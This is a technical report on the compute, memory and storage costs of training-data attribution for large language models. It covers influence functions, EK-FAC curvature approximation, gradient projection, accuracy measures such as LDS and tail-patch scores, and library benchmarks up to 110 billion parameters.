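# Compute and storage costs of training-data attribution for frontier language models

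## What training-data attribution computes and what has to be paid for

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's output on a given input. Developers use it to find mislabelled or poisoned examples, to choose data for later training, and to judge whether a language model is reproducing one passage from its training set or combining many. The best-founded methods that avoid retraining compare gradients, and for a large language model, the compute and storage those gradients require limit how much of the training set anyone can search.

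A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its parameters are its adjustable numbers, often billions of them. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss on a training example is high where the model gave the actual next token a low probability. Training lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes a gradient, which lists how fast the loss would rise if each parameter increased slightly, and then moves the parameters in the opposite direction. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters. Most training is pretraining, a long pass over general text; fine-tuning is a shorter phase on selected examples.

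### The counterfactual question

Attribution starts from the question of what a model would have output if a particular example had been missing from its training data. The query is the output under study together with its prompt, and the candidate examples are the training sequences scored against it. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) instead ask what adding another copy of a sequence would change. For a small enough change in a sequence's weight in the training loss, raising and lowering that weight have equal and opposite effects.

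The most literal way to measure a training example's influence is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) uses an 8-billion-parameter model and a corpus of 365 million passages, or about 160 billion tokens. Leaving out each passage in turn would take 365 million training runs, and even one is expensive.

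Deleting one example at a time also misses redundancy. If two passages state the same fact, removing either one may change nothing, even though the model learned the fact from them. The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, addresses this by averaging an example's effect over every possible subset of the others. This takes 2ᴺ training runs for N examples, or about a million for twenty examples (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026, *Bergson*). Another method needs fewer training runs. It trains models on random subsets and fits a linear model that predicts the output from which examples were included. An accurate fit can still need tens or even hundreds of thousands of trained models (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023, *TRAK*).

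Randomness in training increases the compute that attribution needs. Training starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid et al., 2025) therefore argues that the proper counterfactual concerns the distribution of outputs over many runs, from which a single retrained model is one noisy sample.

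### The influence formula

Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation on the finished model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought them into machine learning. In place of deleting an example, the method asks what happens if the example's weight in the training loss changes by a tiny amount ε. The best parameters shift a little in response, and the output shifts with them. The rate of that shift at ε = 0 is the influence:

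influence = − (query gradient)ᵀ × (curvature)⁻¹ × (training gradient)

The query gradient describes how a small change in each parameter affects the measured output, usually the log-probability of the model's completion. The training gradient does the same for the loss on the candidate example. The Hessian is a matrix that describes the curvature of the average training loss around the trained parameters. Setting ε to −1/N turns the influence into an estimate of the effect of removing one of N examples.

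A model with two parameters, a and b, is small enough to work through by hand. It predicts a·x₁ + b·x₂, and its loss is half the squared error. Training on the four examples below gives a = 2 and b = 1.

| Example | x₁ | x₂ | Target | Prediction | Gradient of the loss (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 5 | 4 | (−2, 0) |
| B | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 | (2, 0) |
| C | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | (0, −1) |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | (0, 1) |

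The query is the model's prediction for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1, which is 3, and its gradient is (1, 1). The average loss has a curvature of 2 along a and 0.5 along b, with no interaction between them, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse curvature scales its first component by 0.5 and its second by 2. Example A's gradient becomes (−1, 0), which gives an influence of 1, and example C's becomes (0, −2), which gives an influence of 2.

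Without the curvature, the order would be reversed, because multiplying the raw gradients gives 2 for A and 1 for C. A has the larger gradient, but the data constrain its parameter more tightly than C's, so removing A changes the output less. Retraining confirms this: the output falls from 3 to 2.5 without A and to 2 without C. The formula predicts falls of 0.25 and 0.5, half the true size, because only two examples affect each parameter and deleting one also removes half the curvature there. With a thousand examples per parameter, the shortfall would be 0.1%.

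A neural network's true curvature can be zero or negative in some directions, and then it has no usable inverse. To adapt the formula, researchers substitute the Gauss-Newton approximation, which is never negative, and add a constant called damping to the curvature in every direction. The size of this constant can change the ranking. In the toy model, a damping of 1 makes A and C tie at two thirds, and anything larger puts A first again.

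The correction also improves accuracy in real networks. Grosse and colleagues compared influence estimates with plain gradient products on several small networks and an 810-million-parameter language model, and the plain products were less accurate on all of them. On the language model, the sequences with the highest plain products had no noticeable relation to the query.

### Four costs

Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) identifies two compute-intensive operations in this calculation: applying the inverse curvature and computing gradients for all the candidate examples. Keeping the gradients for later questions adds two more such operations, storing and searching them.

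The gradient pass is the largest expense. Each candidate needs a forward pass through the network for its loss and a backward pass for its gradient, which is the same work as training on it once. Grosse and colleagues estimate that covering a whole pretraining corpus would cost as much as pretraining itself, which was millions of dollars for the models of 2023. A naive search would repeat the gradient pass for every query. Training gradients don't depend on the query, so many queries can share one pass, which is called query batching.

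The curvature matrix takes a lot of computation to use because it is so large. For a model with a billion parameters, it has 10¹⁸ entries, and the computation needed to invert it exactly grows with the cube of the number of parameters. Older methods avoided the matrix with an iterative calculation that could take thousands of steps per query, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC, the compact approximation that Grosse and colleagues adopted, needs one computationally intensive fit per model and then only matrix multiplications for each query. Applying the inverse to the query gradient first also saves work, because the resulting vector can be reused for every candidate.

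The uncompressed gradient for one training example is as large as the model. For a model with 7 billion parameters at two bytes each, that is 14 gigabytes, so the gradients for a fine-tuning set of 2.2 million examples would take up about 31 petabytes. Grosse and colleagues judged that reading full gradients back from disk would be slower than recomputing them. Storing gradients is therefore worthwhile only after heavy compression, usually by random projection, which turns each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. The collection of compressed gradients is called a gradient index.

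Search compares a query with every entry in that index. This takes little arithmetic, but the processor has to load the entries from disk. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) reports one configuration in which loading took 96 per cent of the query time.

Which costs recur depends on whether the gradients stay on disk:

| Cost | If gradients are recomputed | If gradients are stored |
|---|---|---|
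| Gradient for every candidate | Again for each batch of queries | Once per model |
| Curvature approximation | One fit per model, then a small product per query | One fit per model, then a small product per query |
| Storage | Curvature statistics only | One write, then disk space for as long as the index is in use |
| Search | Part of the gradient pass | A read of the index for each batch of queries |

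Li and colleagues measured both arrangements on GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model, using about 119 million tokens of training text and a batch of 487 queries. EK-FAC took 7 hours to fit and occupied 2.1 GiB, then took 20 hours to answer the queries because it recomputed every training gradient. LoGra, a projection method, took 37 minutes to build an index and 211 seconds to answer the same queries, but its index filled 575 GiB, roughly a thousand times the size of the text. EK-FAC was more accurate, scoring 0.39 to LoGra's 0.31 on the linear datamodeling score, a measure that relies on retraining.

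### Measures of accuracy

The most direct test is leave-one-out retraining, which deletes an example, trains the model again, and compares the measured change with the predicted one. It requires a training run for each deleted example, repeated enough times to average out the randomness of training. Li and colleagues ran it on GPT-2 small with only 1,024 training sequences. They deleted 50 of them one at a time and repeated everything with 50 random seeds, for a total of 2,550 training runs. The rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.40 for their own method and 0.36 for LoGra. *dattri-LLM* (2026) applies the test to a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B, by replaying a training trajectory with one sequence left out, for each of 50 sequences. Each replay measures the effect in one particular training run, and 50 sequences are a small sample of any large training set.

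The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced, tests predictions about groups of training examples. The evaluator draws equal-sized random subsets of the training data, trains a model on each, and records each model's output on the query. The attribution method being tested predicts each output by adding up its scores for the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs, averaged over queries, so 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation. Because the prediction is a sum, it cannot account for two passages that make each other redundant.

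Park and colleagues estimate that a stable score takes 100 to 500 trained models. Li and colleagues trained five models on each of 100 subsets containing half the data, which takes as much computation as 250 full training runs. Once trained, the same models can be used to evaluate any number of attribution methods. This is feasible for GPT-2 small, but for a model whose pretraining costs millions of dollars, even 100 runs on half the data would cost fifty times as much as the original pretraining. Chang and colleagues rule the measure out for full-scale pretraining, and Li and colleagues likewise dropped it for their models of 7 and 70 billion parameters.

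At small scale the LDS separates the methods clearly. Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, retrained it 400 times on subsets, and scored four methods:

| Method | What it works from | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run, differentiated step by step | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints along the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final checkpoint | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | The final checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

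EK-FAC has an LDS of 0.26 here and 0.39 in the experiment by Li and colleagues, but the two results come from different training set-ups, and LDS values can be compared only within the same set-up.

For large models, the usual substitute is the tail-patch score, which Chang and colleagues devised. They take the final checkpoint, perform one extra training step on a single retrieved example, and record how much the probability of the queried text rises. The score averages this increase over the ten highest-ranked examples for each query. Their 5,415 factual queries would need about 54,000 such steps, which is negligible next to pretraining. Li and colleagues train on all the retrieved examples in one step and set the learning rate by hand, so the two groups' figures are not comparable.

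Evidence that the tail-patch score tracks retraining is encouraging but limited to small models. On GPT-2 small, Li and colleagues found that the score rose with the LDS across gradient-based methods. The exception was a method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, and they suspect that a test that takes a gradient step favours methods that look for large gradients. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) checks the score against full retraining without the 20, 50 or 100 top-ranked examples. The method it proposes also does best in that check, which used only four test samples. The tail-patch score covers only the retrieved examples, so it would not reveal that a search had missed the most influential passage in the corpus.

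### How far influence functions stand in for retraining

The fourth yardstick came from research into why influence functions predict the results of retraining well for simple models but badly for neural networks. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) traces the mismatch to five sources, three of which account for most of it. First, retraining starts from random parameters, whereas the formula describes a shift away from the trained ones. Second, damping holds the parameters near their old values. Third, developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum, so a model that resumes training without an example changes mostly because it has trained for longer. The other two sources, the straight-line approximation and the inexact inverse, contribute far less.

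Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions approximate what they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), rather than the effect of retraining. The PBRF starts from the trained parameters and finds the new ones that best balance three aims: fitting the chosen example better or worse, keeping predictions on the training data close to the old predictions, and keeping the parameters close to their old values. On networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, influence functions matched the PBRF far better than they matched retraining from scratch. For a small fully connected network, the rank correlation was 0.99 with the PBRF and 0.01 with retraining. For a deeper network, ResNet-20, it was 0.76 with the PBRF and −0.06 with retraining. The lowest correlation with the PBRF was 0.52.

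Computing the PBRF takes a separate optimisation for every example tested. Bae and colleagues ran each for half as many passes over the data as the original training, which takes less compute than retraining but still far too much for a frontier model. Grosse and colleagues approximated the PBRF for five queries on their 810-million-parameter model, and doubted that anyone could solve the optimisation accurately for large models. The support for their estimates at 52 billion parameters therefore comes from a check on a model less than a fiftieth of that size.

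Agreement with the PBRF shows that a method approximates its target well, but Grosse and colleagues leave open whether that target captures what happened in training. They expect influence functions to miss abrupt, nonlinear events, such as the formation of a new circuit in the network. Mlodozeniec and colleagues interpret influence functions more favourably, deriving them as a limit of differentiating through the training run, without the classical assumption that the loss has a simple bowl shape.

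*MAGIC* (2025) reports near-exact predictions, and its score of 0.98 shows that the effect of changing the data is predictable, at least in a short fine-tuning run. EK-FAC and TrackStar must therefore lose much of their accuracy because they use a single checkpoint and approximate curvature. MAGIC avoids that loss by running the training itself and saving intermediate states. Quirke and colleagues note that such methods cannot be applied to the pretraining of a model whose developer released only the final checkpoint.

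The approximations mainly preserve the broad ranking of training examples by influence. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses a method that replaces the network with a linear model and then projects the gradients. The linear approximation introduces substantial error but still separates highly influential examples from uninfluential ones. Projection can also add significant error, and with too few dimensions the method may not reliably identify the influential examples.

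## Computing a gradient for every training example

Searching a corpus with a finished model takes at least as much compute as the gradient pass. Developers can fit the curvature on a sample, compress the index and speed up the search, but they still have to compute a gradient for every candidate unless they leave some out or record the gradients during training.

Existing software already runs fairly close to that floor. *GraSS* (2025) tested a faster way to compress gradients on Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. Its compression step processed tokens 2.6 times as fast as LoGra's, but the whole job of computing, compressing and saving the gradients ran only about 17 per cent faster. Compression must therefore have taken up about a quarter of LoGra's running time, so even instant compression would have sped up the job by less than a third.

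### Six operations per parameter per token

A language model spends most of its computation multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. If a layer has weight matrix W and receives the vector a at one token position, its output is Wa. Each parameter in W takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

The backward pass starts from the loss and works back towards the input. By the time it reaches this layer, it has already produced the output gradient g, which lists how fast the loss would change with each number in the layer's output. Two more products follow:

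- The weight gradient, gaᵀ, multiplies every entry of g by every entry of a, which gives one number per parameter.
- The input gradient, Wᵀg, carries the calculation back to the previous layer, where it serves as the output gradient.

Each product takes another 2 operations per parameter, so the total is 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) uses this figure to estimate training compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* also counts twice as many operations for the backward pass as for the forward pass, and notes that the parameter update is often small enough to ignore. Training a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 48 billion operations per token.

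The estimate omits the attention mechanism's comparisons between token positions, because they involve no parameters. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* puts their compute at T/(8D) of the rest, where T is the number of tokens in the sequence and D is the length of the vector that represents each token. When D is 8,192, they add less than 1 per cent for sequences of 512 tokens and 12.5 per cent for sequences of 8,192.

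In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel blocks, so the figure of 6 operations per parameter per token applies only to the parameters that token uses. To save memory, developers can discard intermediate results during the forward pass and recompute them during the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the figure to 8.

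Attribution at the final checkpoint skips only the parameter update, so the same estimate applies. Searching the whole corpus therefore takes about as much compute as training did, or as much as one epoch if the developer trained on the corpus several times.

Grosse and colleagues point out that without query batching, every query would require repeating this computation. The curvature correction can add more computation. *Traceprop* (2026) counts a second full pass if the developer uses the whole training set to collect the statistics for K-FAC, the simpler approximation from which EK-FAC derives.

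### Separating one example from its batch

Training needs only the sum of the gradients for a batch of examples, which one large matrix multiplication per layer produces directly. Attribution needs each example's gradient separately, and each is as large as the sum. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) gives a size of 16 GB per gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model. At that size, separate gradients for 16 examples would fill 256 GB, which is more than the 141 GB of memory on an H200, an Nvidia graphics processor for data centres.

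Researchers had already met this problem in differentially private training, which limits how much any one example can affect the model, so it has to measure the size of each example's gradient. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (Bu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes two straightforward solutions, but running a separate backward pass for each example is too slow, and storing every gradient in the batch takes too much memory. The paper cites a test on GPT-2 large (774 million parameters) in which two existing programs could not fit even one example on a 24 GB processor. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) adapted a workaround for language models. It relies on the fact that a layer's gradient for one example is the product of two smaller matrices, so software can calculate the gradient's size from them without forming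 the gradient.

The same structure is useful for attribution. Over a sequence of T tokens, a layer's weight gradient is the sum of one product per token:

weight gradient = g₁a₁ᵀ + g₂a₂ᵀ + … + g_T·a_Tᵀ

The software can either add up the products and keep the full matrix, or keep the vectors a and g for every token, which are the factors of the gradient. Both forms are exact. For a layer with N_i inputs and N_o outputs, the full matrix contains N_i·N_o numbers and the factors contain T(N_i + N_o). The factors are therefore smaller when

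T < N_i·N_o / (N_i + N_o)

Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, contains layers on both sides of this threshold. For a sequence of 512 tokens, the sizes are:

| Layer | Numbers in the full matrix | Numbers in the factors | Factors are smaller below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward layer, 3,584 inputs and 18,944 outputs | 67.9 million | 11.5 million | 3,014 tokens |
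| Attention key layer, 3,584 inputs and 512 outputs | 1.8 million | 2.1 million | 448 tokens |
| The same feed-forward layer after projection to 64 inputs and 64 outputs | 4,096 | 65,536 | 32 tokens |

In the wide feed-forward layer, the factors take up about a sixth of the space of the full matrix. After projection, the matrix is almost always smaller than the factors, because projection shrinks it much more.

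The form that takes less space can require more arithmetic. To compare two gradients through their factors, the software takes every pair of token positions, one from each sequence, multiplies the similarity of their inputs by the similarity of their output gradients, and adds up the results. Two sequences of 512 tokens have 262,144 such pairs. Building the full matrix takes more arithmetic at the start, but each later comparison then takes much less. For the feed-forward layer in the table, the full matrix requires less total arithmetic than the factors when there are six or more queries of 512 tokens, provided that the query gradients are already stored as full matrices.

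*dattri-LLM*, a software library published in September 2026, estimates the resources needed to build the full matrix or use the factors, and picks whichever needs less for each layer and operation. Its developers tested this on Pythia-410M, which has 410 million parameters, with sequences of 32 to 2,048 tokens. The automatic choice was never more than about 2.8 per cent slower than the faster of the two fixed choices. Always building the full matrix took 16 to 50 per cent longer for sequences of up to 512 tokens, and always using the factors took about 17 per cent longer at 2,048 tokens.

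### Leaving out the weight gradient

Working from factors also reduces the 6 operations per parameter per token to 4. The forward pass produces a, and the chain of input gradients produces g. The other 2 operations compute the batch's summed weight gradient, which isn't needed at a fixed checkpoint because no parameters are updated. Bu and colleagues use the same shortcut in private training, where they divide the backward pass into two parts that take equal compute and skip the unnecessary one.

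Projection can keep most of this saving. LoGra, introduced in *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024), multiplies a and g by small matrices during the backward pass, then forms the product of the two shortened vectors. It never constructs the full gradient. If it keeps 64 numbers on each side of the feed-forward layer above, these steps take about 2 per cent of the arithmetic needed for the full weight gradient, and the total for that layer is about 4.04 operations per parameter. A method that needs the full gradient matrix for each example saves nothing, because it has to compute the full product.

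The measured saving is smaller than expected from the operation count. Six operations should take 50 per cent longer than four, but *dattri-LLM* reports that standard capture on Pythia-410M took only 7 to 19 per cent longer than capture without the weight gradient. The timings include projection, curvature and scoring, which the shortcut doesn't affect, and the model is probably too small to keep the processor fully occupied with matrix multiplication. The paper doesn't repeat the comparison on a larger model, so the figure of 4 remains a theoretical estimate for frontier models.

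### Measured speed and memory

The same developers measured how the cost grows with model size. They ran Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 110 billion parameters on four H200 processors and scored 512 training sequences of 512 tokens each. They used one query for models up to 32 billion parameters and four for the two largest. The gradients covered the attention and feed-forward layers but not the layers that convert tokens to vectors and back. Where the software allowed it, projection kept 64 numbers on each side of a layer. The measured times include computing the gradients, fitting the curvature and scoring, but not loading the model.

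The table gives the speed of dattri-LLM for plain gradient products, which omit the curvature correction, and for EK-FAC on projected gradients. With 512-token sequences, one sequence per second on four processors equals 128 tokens per second per processor.

| Parameters | Plain products, sequences per second | Plain products, tokens per processor-second | EK-FAC, sequences per second | EK-FAC, tokens per processor-second |
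|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 613 | 78,500 | 337 | 43,100 |
| 3 billion | 186 | 23,800 | 116 | 14,800 |
| 14 billion | 49.9 | 6,390 | 38.6 | 4,940 |
| 72 billion | 8.6 | 1,100 | 7.2 | 920 |
| 110 billion | 6.9 | 880 | 5.6 | 720 |

For a model with 110 billion parameters, processing a billion tokens would take about 315 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for one hour) with plain products and 390 with EK-FAC. EK-FAC reduces the speed by 45 per cent on the smallest model but by only 19 per cent on the largest, where the gradient pass takes most of the time.

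These rates come from a very short run of about 262,000 tokens, which the smallest model processed in under a second, so fixed overheads strongly affect the small-model figures. On a long run, the developer could also spread the work of fitting the curvature over many more tokens. Extrapolating the rates to more processors is safer than extrapolating them to longer runs. Quirke and colleagues note that separate groups of processors can each work through their own share of the data without communicating, whereas in ordinary training they have to combine their gradients at every step.

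The benchmark compared dattri-LLM with three other libraries: Bergson, which Quirke and colleagues developed; LogIX, which Choe and colleagues released with LoGra; and Kronfluence, an open-source implementation of EK-FAC. The last two columns show the largest model each library completed without running out of memory. The largest model tested had 110 billion parameters.

| Library | Projects gradients | Stores gradients for reuse | Splits one model across processors | Largest model, plain products | Largest model, EK-FAC |
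|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dattri-LLM | Yes | Yes | Yes | 110 billion | 110 billion |
| Bergson | Yes | Yes | Yes | 110 billion | 7 billion |
| LogIX | Yes | Yes | No | 32 billion | 32 billion |
| Kronfluence | No | No | Yes | 7 billion | 3 billion |

LogIX ran models only up to 32 billion parameters because it puts a complete copy of the model on each processor. At two bytes per parameter, the 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 145 GB, slightly more than an H200 can hold. Bergson and Kronfluence were limited by the memory needed for the curvature, which both keep at full size. For EK-FAC on a 7-billion-parameter model with a batch of one example, Bergson needed about 440 GB across four processors, while dattri-LLM needed 28.5 GB on one.

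On average, dattri-LLM ran 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library, but its developers ran the benchmark themselves, and some of the other libraries did more computation. Kronfluence processed full gradients, and Bergson fitted full-size curvature even when it projected the gradients. For EK-FAC, the fairest comparison is with LogIX, which also works in the projected space. dattri-LLM was 6.8 times as fast as LogIX on a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 2.3 times as fast on a 32-billion-parameter model.

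Even those ratios may overstate its advantage over LogIX. In the benchmark, LogIX computed plain products for the 7-billion-parameter model at about 4,400 tokens per processor-second. Choe and colleagues recorded 4,696 tokens per second when computing and saving projected gradients from an 8-billion-parameter model on a single A100, an older and slower processor. The workloads differ, but the similar speeds on such different hardware suggest that the short benchmark understates how fast LogIX would be on a long run.

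The gap between libraries in plain products nearly closes when batch sizes are equal. The dattri-LLM developers tested four libraries on Pythia-410M with 1,024 sequences, one query and one A40 GPU. With projection, Bergson took 39 seconds, dattri-LLM 41 and LogIX 68. Without it, dattri-LLM took 45 seconds, Kronfluence 50 and Bergson 53, while LogIX ran out of memory. The developers attribute the similar times to the forward and backward pass, which makes up most of the computation in any library that runs the model once. The times differed more for full-size EK-FAC, at 223 seconds for dattri-LLM, 278 for Bergson and 347 for Kronfluence.

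The memory limits also depend on the set-up. Quirke and colleagues ran their own comparison on a machine with eight A100s. After replacing Kronfluence's tool for splitting a model across processors, which had failed in their tests, they could run Kronfluence on models of up to 32 billion parameters for plain products and 14 billion for EK-FAC. Both sizes are more than four times those it reached in the dattri-LLM benchmark. Bergson reached 72 billion parameters for plain products and 14 billion for EK-FAC on the same machine.

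All the Qwen models in the benchmark use every parameter for every token, so the results don't show how the libraries handle mixture-of-experts models. Quirke and colleagues report that neither Bergson nor Kronfluence can capture gradients from expert blocks in the format that recent mixture-of-experts models use. Those blocks usually hold most of the model's parameters, so a search with either library would leave out most of each gradient.

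## Influence functions with EK-FAC on models of up to 52 billion parameters

Before 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues applied them to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. They still had to compute a gradient for every candidate, but they made the curvature correction cheap and let many queries share one gradient pass. Their calculation has four steps:

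1. Fit an approximation of the curvature, once per model.
2. Compute the query gradient.
3. Multiply the query gradient by the inverse curvature to get a corrected query gradient.
4. Compute the gradient of each candidate sequence and multiply it by the corrected query gradient to get a score.

### The older iterative solver

Koh and Liang had applied the inverse curvature with an algorithm called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). LiSSA never builds the curvature matrix. Software can multiply that matrix by a vector without writing the matrix out, and LiSSA recovers the inverse from many such multiplications. For an ordinary number c between 0 and 2, the same idea is a geometric series:

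1/c = 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + (1 − c)³ + …

The matrix version starts from the query gradient v and repeats the following update:

new estimate = v + (I − α(G + λI)) × old estimate

Here G is the Gauss-Newton curvature, λ is the damping, I is the identity matrix and α is a step size. Each update approximates G using a random batch of training examples. After enough updates, multiplying the result by α gives the corrected query gradient.

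The number of updates depends on how uneven the curvature is. The step size has to be small enough for the direction with the highest curvature, which makes progress slow where the curvature is low. In the toy model with curvatures of 2 and 0.5, a step size of 0.5 gives the exact answer along the first parameter immediately. Along the second, each update removes a quarter of the remaining error, so it takes 16 updates to come within 1 per cent. If the highest curvature were a thousand times the lowest, it would take about 4,600. Curvature in neural networks is very uneven, so an accurate result can take thousands of updates, and LiSSA has to repeat them for every query.

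Stopping after J updates distorts the result because it has nearly the same effect as adding 1/(αJ) to the damping (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025, *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*). The extra damping mostly suppresses the low-curvature directions.

### Two small matrices in place of one enormous matrix

K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates the matrix itself, so a developer can invert it once and reuse the result. It first simplifies the matrix by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block of curvature per layer. A layer with M inputs and P outputs has MP parameters, so its block has MP rows and MP columns. A feed-forward layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs has 268 million parameters and a block with 7.2 × 10¹⁶ entries.

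The second simplification uses the structure of the gradient. At one token position, the layer's weight gradient is gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is its output gradient. For a language model, the Gauss-Newton curvature is the average product of this gradient with itself, provided that the "correct" next token comes from the model's own predictions and not from the training text. Take one parameter that connects input i to output j and another that connects input k to output l. Their entry in the curvature block is the average of

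(aᵢ × aₖ) × (gⱼ × gₗ)

K-FAC averages the two brackets separately and then multiplies the averages. This is exact if a layer's inputs and output gradients are statistically independent. Every entry in the block then comes from two much smaller matrices:

- A, the average of aaᵀ, has M rows and M columns.
- S, the average of ggᵀ, has P rows and P columns.

In the example layer, A and S together have 1.14 billion entries, about 63 million times fewer than the full block. If V is the layer's part of the query gradient, arranged as a P × M matrix, the corrected gradient before damping is S⁻¹VA⁻¹.

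Inverting the two matrices takes O(M³ + P³) operations, while inverting the full block would take O((MP)³). For the example layer, M³ + P³ is 3.6 × 10¹³ and (MP)³ is 1.9 × 10²⁵.

### The eigenvalue correction

K-FAC can misestimate the curvature when a layer's inputs and output gradients are related. Suppose a layer has one input, a, and one output, with gradient g, and two kinds of token occur equally often. One kind has a² = 9 and g² = 1, and the other has a² = 1 and g² = 9. The true curvature is the average of a²g², which is 9 because the product is 9 for both kinds. K-FAC instead multiplies the average of a² by the average of g², both of which are 5, and gets 25.

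EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC identifies but measures the curvature along each one. The directions come from eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching. The fit works as follows:

1. Run training text through the model and average the matrices A and S.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of A and S. Each pair of eigenvectors, one from A and one from S, gives one direction in the layer's parameter space, for a total of MP directions.
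3. Run text through the model again and record the mean squared gradient along each direction. These MP measurements, written Λ, replace the eigenvalues that K-FAC would have obtained by multiplication.

In the layer with one input and one output, the measurement gives the correct value of 9.

To correct a query gradient, the software rotates it into these directions, divides each component by the measured curvature plus damping, and rotates it back:

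corrected gradient = Q_S [(Q_Sᵀ V Q_A) ÷ (Λ + λ)] Q_Aᵀ

The columns of Q_A and Q_S are the eigenvectors of A and S, and the division is entry by entry. Grosse and colleagues set the damping in each layer to a tenth of the average value in Λ. For the example layer, the four matrix multiplications take about as much arithmetic as the gradients of 53 sequences of 512 tokens. For the same query, LiSSA could need thousands of updates, each on a batch of examples.

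Measuring Λ also partly solves a problem specific to sequences. A sequence's gradient is the sum of its tokens' gradients. If the token gradients were unrelated, the curvature for T tokens would be T times that for one token, and if they were identical, it would be T² times as large. At 512 tokens, these two cases differ by a factor of 512. The true scaling probably varies by direction, because a text's topic persists across tokens more than its grammatical roles do. Grosse and colleagues estimated A and S as if tokens were independent, but measured Λ with the gradients of whole sequences. This gives an unbiased estimate of the curvature along each direction but leaves out interactions between directions.

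Drawing next tokens from the model's predictions adds some randomness, which is probably why repeating EK-FAC with the same settings sometimes gave different results in tests reported in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025).

The EK-FAC fit can use a small sample of the training data. *Concept Influence* (2026) used 5,000 examples by default to fit A and S, and saved the results to disk for later runs.

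### Memory for the curvature

For each layer, EK-FAC stores M² numbers for the eigenvectors of A, P² for those of S, and MP for Λ. Relative to the layer's own MP parameters, the extra memory is

(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

For the layer with 8,192 inputs and 32,768 outputs, this is 0.25 + 4 + 1, or 5.25 times the parameters. The minimum is 3 times, for a layer with equal numbers of inputs and outputs. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two figures for the feed-forward and attention layers of GPT-NeoX, an open-source model design.

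In a 52-billion-parameter model of typical proportions, the feed-forward layers hold about 35 billion parameters. EK-FAC would need to store roughly 180 billion numbers for these layers, or about 730 GB at four bytes each, in addition to the model itself.

For their largest model, Grosse and colleagues therefore divided each layer's inputs into two groups, did the same with the outputs, and ignored interactions between groups. A and S each become two smaller blocks that together take up half the original space. Λ stays the same size, so the extra memory for the example layer falls from 5.25 to 3.125 times the parameters. They tested the approximation with five queries on the 810-million-parameter model, where the influence scores correlated only slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC.

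### Many queries in one gradient pass

Because the curvature correction took so little compute, computing the candid training examples' gradients was by far the most compute-intensive step in most of the experiments. Query batching shares this work across many queries, but all the corrected query gradients have to fit in memory, and only a handful fit at full size.

Grosse and colleagues compressed the corrected query gradients by reducing their rank. The rank of a matrix is the smallest number of products uwᵀ, where u and w are vectors, that add up to it. Before correction, a layer's query gradient is a sum of one such product per token, so the gradient for a 30-token query has a rank of at most 30. The correction includes an entry-by-entry division by Λ + λ, which usually raises the rank. On the 52-billion-parameter model, however, the researchers found that a rank-32 approximation gave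 almost the same influence scores as the full corrected gradient.

For the example layer, a rank-32 approximation takes 1.3 million numbers and the full matrix takes 268 million, so about 200 compressed queries fit in the space of one uncompressed query. Scoring them also takes little compute, because the software can multiply each u by a candidate's output gradients and each w by its inputs without building the candidate's full weight gradient. Each query adds about 0.16 per cent to the arithmetic of the gradient pass for that layer, so fifty queries add about 8 per cent and about 600 would double it.

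Grosse and colleagues report in their paper that hundreds of queries fit in memory. In a talk about the work, *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions*, Grosse (2023) described batches of about 50. The team usually scanned at least ten million sequences, so a batch of 50 requires computing about 200,000 gradients per query.

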